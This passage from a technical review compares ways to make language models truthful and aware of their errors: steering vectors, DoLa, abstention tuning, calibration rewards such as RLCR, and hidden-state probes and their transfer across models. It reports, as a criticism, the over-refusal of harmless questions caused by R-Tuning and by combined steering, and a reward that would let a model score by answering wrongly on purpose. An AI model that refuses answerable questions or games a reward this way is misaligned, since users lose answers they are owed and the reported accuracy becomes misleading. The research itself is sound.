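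The MMLU results need some caution. Llama-2-7B scored 0.237 before any intervention, which is no better than guessing. The prompts included no examples, so a model may have known an answer but failed to give it in the expected form. For three of the four models, accuracy with either version of CAA was the same as without steering, to three decimals. A vector strong enough to ruin Mistral's open-ended answers should have changed at least a few of up to 1,000 multiple-choice answers, so it may not have been active during the MMLU test.

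Combining methods increased both the gains and the harm. On Llama-2-7B, the researchers combined SEA-T, ROSE and a prompt that has the model analyse the user's intention first. MC1 rose from 0.315 to 0.414, slightly more than the sum of the three separate gains, and the MT-Bench grade fell only from 6.96 to 6.34. But the model refused 81% of a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, up from 40%.

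The running costs differ more clearly than the benefits. The answers varied in length, so time per token, computed here from the averages for Llama-2-7B, is the better measure:

| Method | Seconds per answer | Tokens per answer | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 8.6 | 324 | 27 |
| CAA-H | 8.0 | 301 | 27 |
| SEA-T | 10.2 | 341 | 30 |
| DoLa, upper layers | 10.4 | 237 | 44 |
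| ROSE | 19.3 | 356 | 54 |

Adding a vector adds almost no overhead. SEA slows generation a little and needs extra memory for its projection matrices, about 2.7 gigabytes on this model and 7.4 on the 70B one. ROSE doubles generation time because it runs the model twice. DoLa took 65% longer per token, although Chuang and colleagues had described its delay as small. The difference may come from the implementation, since DoLa has to apply the language head to several layers at every step.

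### Why DoLa worked on one family of models

DoLa barely changed TruthfulQA scores in this test, and on the 70B model it lowered MC1 by 0.029. Chuang and colleagues had originally reported large gains on Meta's first-generation LLaMA models. On the 7B version, MC1 rose from 0.256 to 0.322 and MC2 from 0.406 to 0.638. Si and colleagues suggest that the prompts explain the difference, since the original tests included worked examples and theirs did not.

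*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a test that counts against this explanation. The test applied DoLa to ten models from seven families, with six examples in every prompt. MC1 rose on two old models, the original LLaMA-7B and Pythia. It stayed the same on five models and fell on three, including Qwen2-72B, where it dropped from 0.44 to 0.39. These were the best results from a search over four ranges of layers and six values of $\beta$, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

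Da Silva and colleagues also found a fault in the original scoring. A multiple-choice test adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, but Chuang and colleagues added up the differences $F$ without first applying the softmax that turns them into probabilities. Log-probabilities are never positive, but $F$ can be, so a longer answer can score higher whether or not it is true. If each token contributes +1, for example, an answer of five tokens scores 5 and an answer of two tokens scores 2. With correct scoring, DoLa's MC2 on LLaMA-7B was 0.52 instead of 0.64, still well above the 0.41 without DoLa.

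To find out why the gain didn't generalise, they tracked the probabilities of right and wrong answers through the layers of several models. Both stayed low through most of the layers and then rose sharply at the same one. In that case, contrasting the final layer with an early one doesn't help. If the early layer gives "Seattle" and "Olympia" a probability of 0.0001 each, dividing the final probabilities by that number leaves their order unchanged. DoLa needs the wrong answer to appear early and the right one to catch up later, which doesn't seem to happen in most of the tested models.

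### What a new model costs

The problem with steering vectors and SEA is more likely the settings than the idea. Following earlier work, Si and colleagues added the CAA vectors at layer 13 with a magnitude of 2 on all three smaller models. The effect of that magnitude depends on the length of a model's hidden states. If they typically have length 10 in one model and 50 in another, the same addition changes the first model's states by 20% and the second's by 4%. This might explain why Mistral lost most of its MT-Bench grade with CAA-H and the other small models lost less, though Si and colleagues did not measure the lengths.

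They concluded that settings often fail to carry over between model families and even between versions, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. SEA-T used the same settings on all three smaller models and improved MC1 on one. On the 70B model, it kept slightly more of the variation and again edited ten layers, and the model collapsed. Other settings might have prevented this, so the result is better evidence of the risk of using untested settings than of a flaw in SEA itself.

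Each new model also needs its own vector, because one model's hidden states have no fixed relation to another's unless a learned mapping connects them. Although the method is training-free, an engineer still has to run the examples through each new model (SEA-T used 2,000 pairs), try several layers and strengths, and compare the results on labelled questions that were not used to compute the vector. The comparison should include open-ended answers, given what happened to the 70B model. At the 8.6 seconds per answer measured for Llama-2-7B, trying five layers and five strengths on 100 requests each would take about six hours on one A100 processor, which is manageable.

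Da Silva and colleagues also tested function vectors and task vectors, which are meant to replace the examples in a prompt with a single vector. They used up to 36 models and searched every layer of each for the best place to insert the vector. Even with this search, the results varied widely, and many models showed no improvement.

### Steering compared with fine-tuning

Early work on truthfulness mostly compared the interventions with one another. Inference-time intervention (ITI), a 2023 method, steers the model using a linear classifier trained on TruthfulQA itself. Chuang and colleagues report that on LLaMA-7B, ITI raised the share of truthful free answers from 30.4% to 49.1%, while DoLa raised it to 42.1%. On MC1, DoLa scored higher, with 0.322 against 0.259 for ITI. ITI relied more on the labels, since it trained its classifier on them, while DoLa used them only to choose between two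 ranges of layers. The comparison did not include a fine-tuned model.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the comparison with fine-tuning directly, though not for truthfulness. They tested whether each method could make Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. For each of 500 concepts there were 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. A language model graded the presence of the concept, the relevance of the answer and its fluency from 0 to 2 each, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. The study also measured how well each method detects a concept in existing text:

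| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to the hidden states) | Not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, 2B model only | Not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

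The difference of averages was the best method for detecting concepts but a poor one for steering, and the probe's direction was even worse for steering. A direction can help detect a concept even if the model doesn't use that direction to produce it. The same may be true of truthfulness, so a probe's high AUROC is not evidence that steering along its direction will correct errors.

LoReFT beat LoRA by editing hidden states, so such editing isn't the weakness in itself. In both LoReFT and ReFT-r1, gradients shaped the edit to produce the wanted text. Training alone isn't enough, though, since a simpler trained vector without ReFT-r1's added detection objective scored only 0.026.

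The test conditions mostly favoured steering. Fine-tuning used only the 72 positive examples for each concept, while the difference of averages used all 144. The steering methods also used the best of 14 strengths for each concept, chosen on half of the test instructions and scored on the other half. Fine-tuned models had no such setting. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model wrote the negative ones, so the difference-of-averages vector could partly reflect differences between the two models' writing, which may have hurt that method.

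Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break hidden states down into many separate features, may have been underrated. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and name the features, and came close to LoRA's result on the same benchmark. However, their method needs this labelled data in addition to the training that the autoencoder already required.

It is uncertain how far this applies to truthfulness, because a prompt can easily make a model mention a bridge, but an instruction to be truthful can't supply a fact the model lacks. A fair test would include a model fine-tuned on the same labelled examples that the steering method uses to compute its directions. Si and colleagues did not include a fine-tuned model, so it is unclear whether a LoRA run would have improved Llama-3.1-8B by more or less than ROSE's 0.14.

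## Retraining a language model to know when it is wrong

Retraining can add expressions of doubt to a model's answers, whereas a probe can flag a doubtful answer but leaves its text unchanged. Some researchers fine-tune a model to say "I don't know", some fine-tune it to predict whether its answer is right, and others use reinforcement learning to reward confidence that matches the outcome. Few also fitted a probe to the original model and tested it on the same questions, so it is harder to tell whether changing the weights helps detect errors.

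### Training a model to abstain

The best-known early method is *R-Tuning* (2023). As *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes it, an engineer first has the model answer a set of training questions. Where the model is wrong, the engineer replaces the reference answer with a refusal such as "I don't know", then fine-tunes the model on the whole set.

The original experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which are now obsolete. The tuned models had much higher accuracy on the questions they answered than ordinary models had on all questions. This comparison favours models that abstain. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and after tuning it leaves 50 unanswered, including 15 it would have got right. It then gets 45 of the other 50 right, an accuracy of 90%, but gives 15 fewer right answers than before.

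The main risk of the method is that the model declines questions it could have answered. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes much of this over-refusal to conflicting labels. R-Tuning has the model answer each question only once, so a question it would get right 60% of the time has a 40% chance of getting the refusal label. Two questions with very similar hidden states can therefore get opposite labels, and the tuned model may then decline both. A variant that assigned refusals by comparing a score with a threshold still led to significant over-refusal.

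A more recent paper, *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), samples several answers to estimate how well the model knows each fact, and adjusts the strength of the training signal accordingly. It reports that the model learned to express uncertainty and kept its accuracy on questions it could answer.

### Fine-tuning a model to grade answers

If a model gives the probability that its answer is correct instead of refusing, the user can decide what to do with the answer. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models to produce this probability and compared the results with those of a probe on a frozen model. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, and trained on about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 datasets.

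The study compared three trained estimators. The first was a small neural network that took the frozen model's last layer as input. The second added LoRA adapters, so that training could also change the hidden states. The third also used LoRA, but its estimate was the probability that the model would say "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. The original model wrote all the answers, so the three estimators scored the same text. This makes the study the cleanest available comparison between reading a frozen model's internal signals and retraining the model, although the models it used are old.

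On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the frozen probe beat the training-free methods. When Kapoor and colleagues removed the options, so that the model had to write its own answer, LoRA with a prompt did clearly better than the probe. On these open questions, a probe trained on multiple-choice questions did poorly, while LoRA with a prompt, also trained on multiple-choice questions, beat even a probe trained on open ones.

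About 1,000 graded answers were enough to outperform the simpler baselines, and adding more helped less after about 5,000. The adapters also needed a penalty that kept the model's output distribution close to the original. The penalty lowered average ECE over the six models from 0.299 to 0.108 but hardly changed AUROC, which rose from 0.702 to 0.716.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked whether the estimators had merely learned which questions are hard. They replaced the answers in the training data with wrong options but kept the original labels, so only the question could help predict the label. LoRA with a prompt still did about as well as the frozen probe, but much worse than when trained on the real answers. Classifiers based on general-purpose sentence embeddings, which use only the text, also matched the probe. The probe may therefore have measured little more than how hard the question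 was.

It was not a strong probe, however, since it read the last layer, which gave lower AUROCs than the middle layers in later tests by Lee and colleagues.

The fine-tuned estimators' ranking transferred to new tasks better than their calibration did. Kapoor and colleagues tested them on 62 easy programming problems, although the training data contained no code. The baseline was to ask the unadapted model whether the answer was true. With LoRA and a prompt, AUROC for Mistral-7B rose from 0.662 to 0.851, and ECE fell from 0.702 to 0.214. For the instruction-tuned version, AUROC rose from 0.471 to 0.702, but ECE got slightly worse, from 0.527 to 0.561.

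### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examined what such training teaches. The study used ten small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. The questions were academic (MMLU-Pro), medical (MedMCQA) or arithmetic, such as 48,213 × 87. The academic and arithmetic questions each came in a four-option and a ten-option version, which made five datasets.

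The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so one forward pass gave the probability of every option. Yax and colleagues define a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

$$\mathrm{Con}=1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy over the $M$ options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives probability 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of three others, including the right one. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

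For each model and dataset, the researchers added LoRA adapters and a linear probe on the final hidden state. They trained both to predict the original model's accuracy from the question and its options, before the model had answered. The test questions came from categories not used in training. For example, a model trained on law and biology questions had to predict its accuracy on philosophy questions.

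Before training, the confidence that models stated in words had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the average was 0.73, and the correlation had improved for every model and dataset. Some of the gain may come from replacing a stated number with a probe's output. The study doesn't include a probe on the frozen model for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the gain required changing the weights.

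The average conceals two different results. These are the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B on four-option questions, with the probe either at the end of the network or, in a separate training run, in the middle:

| Questions | Position of the probe | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | End | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | End | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medical | Middle | 0.76 | 0.88 |
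| Arithmetic | Middle | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On the medical questions, the trained confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. It was high for questions the model reliably got right, but also for many it reliably got wrong. It never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, although the model's accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

On arithmetic, the end probe's confidence followed accuracy almost perfectly. This test was closer to the training data, which covered harder multiplication and addition and subtraction of every difficulty. Easy multiplication was held out.

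The other models behaved similarly. On academic and medical questions, the correlation with accuracy was on average 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency, while on arithmetic it was 0.27 higher. Models trained on arithmetic switched to following consistency when tested on academic or medical questions. Models trained on academic or medical questions followed it on all five datasets.

Yax and colleagues attribute the pattern to distance from the training data. They used a separate text-embedding model to measure how far each of 38,581 test questions was from its 100 nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the more the trained confidence resembled consistency instead of accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

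Arithmetic also differs from the other subjects in ways that could matter, since the size of the numbers largely shows how hard a problem is. But the course of training supports the distance explanation. On academic and medical questions, confidence first followed consistency. Later, it followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but never on the new topics.

The models thus seem to learn both a general signal of how settled the answer is and a local record of how well they do on familiar questions. With the probe in the middle of the network, the general signal was just as clear, but the local record largely disappeared. This suggests that the general signal does not simply come from the output probabilities.

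This matters most for errors that a model makes confidently. If an engineer trains a model to predict its accuracy in surgery and pharmacology, and the model keeps picking the same wrong option on an ophthalmology question, it will probably report high confidence in that answer. On unfamiliar topics, the trained confidence therefore misses the same errors as semantic entropy, although it needs no sampling. For multiple-choice questions, an engineer can compute consistency directly from the option probabilities, without training.

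Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from a model's internal signals. That may be too pessimistic, because Tan and colleagues trained probes that detected many errors of this kind. The probes may have succeeded because their labelled training questions were similar to the test questions, in which case the two studies agree. The metacognition study also covers only small models that answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning first.

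### Rewarding honest confidence

Reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound solution and the stated confidence has no effect. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with its answer and receives

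$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The choice of $q$ affects only the last term, which is zero when $q=p$. If the true success rate is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an average penalty of $0.6\times0.4^2+0.4\times0.6^2=0.24$. Stating 1.0 gives a penalty of 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.40. Understating confidence also increases the average penalty. For example, stating 0.5 gives 0.25.

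The penalty alone would create a perverse incentive. A model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of 0 and pay nothing. The reward for correctness prevents this. With honest confidence, the expected total is

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

which rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 and a certain error earns 0.

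Some other penalties that favour honesty lack this property. Under logarithmic loss, an honest 60% confidence brings an average penalty of 0.67, for a total of $0.6-0.67=-0.07$. An answer sure to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would still score 0, so a model could gain by answering wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that a penalty avoids this problem if the difference between its values for right and wrong answers is bounded and the reward for correctness is large enough.

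The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in two separate experiments. One used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would face questions it could not settle. The other experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote 32 responses to each question, each containing its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence. The algorithm then made responses with above-average rewards more likely.

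The comparison included a model trained with the usual reward. Its confidence came from its own statement, from a linear probe on its last layer, or from a classifier (a second copy of the 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to judge the answers). The unfamiliar tasks are averages over six datasets for HotpotQA and five for mathematics:

| Training data and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | AUROC | ECE |
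|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: usual reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: usual reward, probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA: usual reward, classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: usual reward, stated | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
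| Mathematics: usual reward, probe | 72.9% | 0.65 | 0.13 | 52.5% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Mathematics: usual reward, classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics: RLCR, stated | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Mathematics: fine-tuning, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

With the usual reward, the HotpotQA model's ECE equaled its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that assigned near-certainty to every answer would produce these figures. RLCR cut the ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

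A model can have a low ECE and still be poor at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that stated 0.62 for every answer and was right 62% of the time would have an ECE of 0, an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.24. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, so its confidence gave some information, but not much, about which answers were right.

On unfamiliar tasks, models trained with RLCR were better calibrated than the alternatives, but their ECE was still above 0.2. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question, the models' confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1. Compared with the usual reward, RLCR raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks by 2.3 points after training on HotpotQA but lowered it by 1.6 points after training on mathematics.

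The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the ordinary HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. Skipping it cut the RLCR model's answers from 249 tokens to 113, compared with 92 for the ordinary model.

### Later versions of the reward

The main weakness later studies found is in ranking. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), RLCR and two of its successors, CoCA and DCPO, improve the Brier score and ECE during training, but their AUROC, which measures ranking, falls. The models state only a few different confidence values for each question, and reinforcement learning cannot reward values they never state. The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, adds supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement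 learning. It doubled the number of distinct values and improved all three measures without reducing accuracy.

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern on mathematics problems. Models trained with RLCR mostly stated a few high, round confidence values and remained overconfident overall. Models trained with CARE, the paper's own method, used a wider range of values and had the best overall ranking and calibration. RLCR had a lower ECE than CARE only on the kind of task used in training.

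Other successors change the target or the timing. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that RLCR compares each stated confidence with a single outcome, which is either 0 or 1. DCPO mixes this outcome with the share of correct answers in the group of responses. If 20 of 32 responses are right, that share is 0.63, a much less noisy target for a question the model gets right about 60% of the time.

CoCA has the model state its confidence before the answer, and CALIBER has it do so both before and after the reasoning. DCPO and CoCA apply the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence, and the correctness reward only to those that produce the answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses confidence expressed during the reasoning as well as in the final answer. The evidence for each of these changes comes mostly from the paper that proposed it.

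### Probes on reasoning models

In the RLCR experiments, the probe did much worse than retraining. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.24, about what a constant confidence of 0.63 would get, so it had learned almost nothing about individual answers. The comparison is not fully matched, because the probe scored the ordinary model's answers while RLCR scored its own, and the experiments did not include a probe fitted to the RLCR model. The probe also read the last layer, like the one in the study by Kapoor and colleagues.

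A probe on a middle layer can do far better. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a regularised logistic regression to the hidden states of two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, at the last token before the answer, after the model had finished reasoning. They trained the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on TriviaQA and three other sets of factual questions. The best layers were about 60 to 65% of the way through the network, and results on the other three sets got worse in layers closer to the output.

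The probe beat the models' stated confidence in all 24 comparisons of ECE, AUROC and Brier score. On EntityQuestions, which was not used in the training, Qwen's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.529 and an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.014 and 0.913 for the probe.

Xi and colleagues then taught the model to state the probe's score as its confidence. They sampled 20 responses to each training question, computed the probe's score for each response and replaced the model's stated confidence with that score. Another language model rejected responses whose wording no longer matched the number, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of the model on the remaining responses.

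In one example, Qwen had named York as the first British European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 66, so the training data now contained the same wrong answer with a more cautious number. The table shows the ECE for Qwen3-14B, with the average for the three other datasets in the last column:

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | Other datasets |
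|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Probe on the original model | 0.015 | 0.056 |
| Retrained model, stated | 0.024 | 0.113 |

Retraining recovered most of the improvement, but on the other datasets the retrained model's ECE was twice the probe's. Labelling all responses to a question with the average of their scores narrowed the gap slightly, to 0.099. The probe and the retrained model were again compared on different answers, because the retrained model writes its own. Still, a model that learns from a probe's scores has no obvious way to become more reliable than the probe.

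Xi and colleagues also tried training on the share of sampled answers that were correct. This share estimates a model's accuracy on a question better than the probe does, but training on it produced a less well calibrated model. They suggest that success rates vary in ways that the hidden states do not encode, so the model can only memorise this variation. Yax and colleagues' findings on unfamiliar topics are consistent with this explanation.

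The probe mainly identified which questions the model could answer. Among several answers to the same question, its AUROC for separating right from wrong was only 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Picking the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as taking a majority vote. The retrained model probably has the same limitation, since its training labels came from the probe.

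*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a smaller study, compared a probe of an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model's hidden state with the model's stated confidence. The two ranked the forecasts about equally well (both had an AUROC of about 0.76), but the probe's probabilities were better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for stated confidence.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a negative result for a preregistered procedure that fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence. The procedure set each confidence target by the number of correct answers in ten samples, but kept only questions whose most common answer was correct. This filter removed most of the examples that could have taught low confidence, which may have contributed to the failure.

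The results therefore conflict on whether changing the weights improves error detection. Retraining clearly outperformed last-layer probes, but a middle-layer probe was better calibrated than the model that learned from it. None of these studies compared a carefully chosen middle-layer probe, a LoRA estimator and RLCR on the same model's answers, so some of retraining's apparent advantage may come from comparing it with weak probes.

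### Benefits and costs of changing the weights

The clearest benefit of retraining is that the model can state its confidence or refuse in ordinary text, which every customer can read even through an API that hides the model's internals. The training itself requires control of the weights. A refusal also prevents the wrong answer from appearing, whereas a probe's warning needs other software to act on it.

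Some kinds of retraining lack this benefit. Yax and colleagues trained adapters that let the network predict accuracy but leave it unable to answer questions. Kapoor and colleagues likewise used the original weights to answer and the adapted ones to grade the answers. Both methods need an extra pass through the model and, like a probe, produce a separate score.

Training costs differ greatly. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that extracting hidden states and fitting a linear probe took a single processor with 20 gigabytes of memory. The most expensive part was labelling, for which the researchers sampled 100 answers to each question, although fewer are possible. The figures below are those the studies give for their own experiments, on models of different sizes:

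| Method | Training questions or graded answers | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Probe (Xi and colleagues) | 10,000 questions | Fitting a logistic regression to stored hidden states |
| LoRA estimator (Kapoor and colleagues) | About 20,000 graded answers; 1,000 already useful | 1 to 3 GPU-days per run, on four 48-gigabyte processors |
| LoRA with probe (Yax and colleagues) | About 10,000 to 109,000 questions | Five runs for each model and dataset, on an 80-gigabyte processor |
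| RLCR (Damani and colleagues) | 15,000 or 20,000 questions | Generating 480,000 or 640,000 responses and training on them |

The figures for RLCR's responses are based on 32 responses per question in one pass through the data. RLCR also needs more computation whenever the model answers, since its analysis more than doubled the length of HotpotQA answers compared with training on the usual reward, whereas a probe adds almost none.

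Retraining can make a language model less accurate, which a probe cannot do. This is a greater concern than the extra computation, as it is for retrained image classifiers. In the mathematics experiment, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty before applying RLCR. That model had the best calibration, but its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. Its accuracy on mathematics was almost unaffected, so a test on the training task alone would not have shown the loss.

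Retraining also has to be repeated for each new model. The new model may be able to answer questions that the old one got wrong, so reusing the old training data could teach it to refuse those questions or express low confidence in its answers. Probes also need new labels for each model, but refitting a probe doesn't require checking again that the model has kept its other abilities.

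## Transfer from one language model to another

Fitting a probe takes less work than retraining a model, but it still requires labelled answers from every new model, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse detectors. When they report that a detector "transfers" to another model, they can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Three kinds of transfer

In method transfer, an engineer repeats the procedure on the new model, with new labels if the procedure uses them. Good results on several models are enough to show that a method transfers. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested DRIFT on twelve models, they fitted a new probe to each one, so their results concern method transfer. The twelve models might still encode errors in completely different ways.

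Detector transfer applies a detector's fitted weights to another model's hidden states, either directly or through a learned mapping. To demonstrate it, researchers have to freeze the detector and report how much data from the new model they used to learn the mapping. If they used 10,000 labelled answers, the fair comparison is between the transferred detector and an ordinary probe fitted to the same 10,000 answers.

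Observer reading changes only which model writes the text. A generator writes an answer, a different model (the observer) reads it, and the detector scores the observer's hidden states. A convincing test uses answers from a generator that supplied none of the detector's training data. To show that an observer works as well as access to the generator, researchers also need to test a probe of the generator's own hidden states on the same answers.

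| | Hidden states come from | Detector's weights | Needed from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method transfer | The new model | Fitted again | Labelled answers, unless the score is label-free |
| Detector transfer | The new model | Kept | Data for the mapping, with or without labels |
| Observer reading | The same observer as before | Kept | Only its text, plus labels to check the result |

Method transfer is the easiest kind, but it can fail when the procedure includes a fixed setting, as it did for SEA on newer language models and SCALE on vision transformers. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) fitted separate probes at many combinations of layer and token in three models. On questions about film roles, the best position in Mistral-7B was layer 14 at the first token of the answer. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a probe at that position had an AUROC about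 0.07 lower than the best probe for the same model.

### Why a probe's weights do not carry over

A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the hidden state. The hidden state has 2,048 entries in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter one, so a probe for one model has the wrong number of weights for the other.

A probe can fail to transfer between models even when their hidden states have the same length, because entry 17 in one model has no fixed relation to entry 17 in another. Suppose an engineer copies a model, shuffles the entries of its hidden states and rearranges every weight matrix to match. The copy produces exactly the same text as the original, but a probe fitted to the original doesn't work on the copy.

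For example, suppose a model's hidden states have two entries, (3, 1) for wrong answers and (1, 3) for right ones. A probe with weights (1, −1) gives them scores of 2 and −2. In a copy of the model with the entries swapped, wrong answers have the state (1, 3) and right ones (3, 1), so the same probe ranks them backwards. With thousands of entries, the score would usually be unrelated to error, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value.

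A mapping between the two spaces can repair this. The engineer runs the same $n$ texts through both models and records one hidden state per text from each. Row $i$ of the matrix $X$ holds the new model's state for text $i$, and row $i$ of $Y$ holds the old model's. After subtracting the averages, the engineer looks for the matrix $W$ that best turns one into the other:

$$\min_W\;\|XW-Y\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2,\qquad W=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

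The first term is the total squared error, and the second keeps the entries of $W$ small. If the old probe has weights $w$, the probe for the new model has weights $Ww$. In the example, $W$ swaps the two entries, so the new weights are (−1, 1) and the scores are again 2 for wrong answers and −2 for right ones. $W$ does not have to be square, so the two models can have hidden states of different lengths.

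Fitting $W$ requires running many texts through both models, but it doesn't require labels or generating any text. If the hidden states have 4,096 entries and there are fewer than 4,096 texts, many different matrices fit the data perfectly, and the choice between them depends only on the penalty.

The formula also shows a limit of this approach. Multiplying it by $w$ gives

$$Ww=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}(Yw)$$

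The product $Yw$ is the list of scores the old probe gives the shared texts. The engineer would get the same weights by training a new probe to predict those scores. The mapping therefore carries over the old probe's errors and adds no information about which answers the new model gets wrong. If the old probe learned to flag answers about case law because its model was often wrong about them, the mapped probe may flag correct answers from a new model that is reliable on case law.

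A steering vector also has to be transferred from the old model to the new one, but it needs a map $V$ that turns old states into new ones. The vector for the new model is then $V^{\top}v$. Most steering vectors are a difference between two averages, so an engineer who still has the original examples can run them through the new model and recompute the difference. Mapping is useful mainly when the examples are unavailable or when gradients produced the vector.

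Success with a mapped detector would not show that a mapped steering vector works. In AxBench, directions that detected a concept very well were poor at producing it, so a map could preserve detection but lose the effect on generated text. The steering strength would also have to be searched for again.

### A shared detector with an adapter for each model

Bar-Shalom and colleagues' detector, ACT-ViT, learns its mappings from labelled answers instead of fitting them by least squares. Its input is the activation tensor, which contains the hidden state at every layer and token of an answer. The tensor takes up about 0.2 gigabytes for a 512-token answer from a model with 50 layers and 4,096 entries per hidden state.

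ACT-ViT treats the tensor as an image. Each combination of layer and token is a pixel, and the entries of the hidden state are its colour channels. Max pooling, which keeps the largest values, first shrinks the grid to 8 layers by 100 tokens. A linear adapter, with one matrix per language model, then converts every hidden state to a common length. Finally, a small vision transformer predicts from the grid whether the answer is correct. This transformer, called the backbone, is shared by all the language models.

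Bar-Shalom and colleagues used three models and five datasets, which covered trivia, questions that combine several facts (with and without supporting text), film roles and the sentiment of film reviews. To test transfer, they trained the detector on two of the models, froze the backbone and trained only a new adapter on the third. These are AUROCs averaged over the five datasets:

| Detector | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
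|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe on one layer and token | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.859 |
| ACT-ViT, trained from scratch on this model | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.890 |
| Backbone from the other two models, new adapter | 0.825 | 0.822 | 0.894 |
| ACT-ViT, trained on all three models | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.896 |

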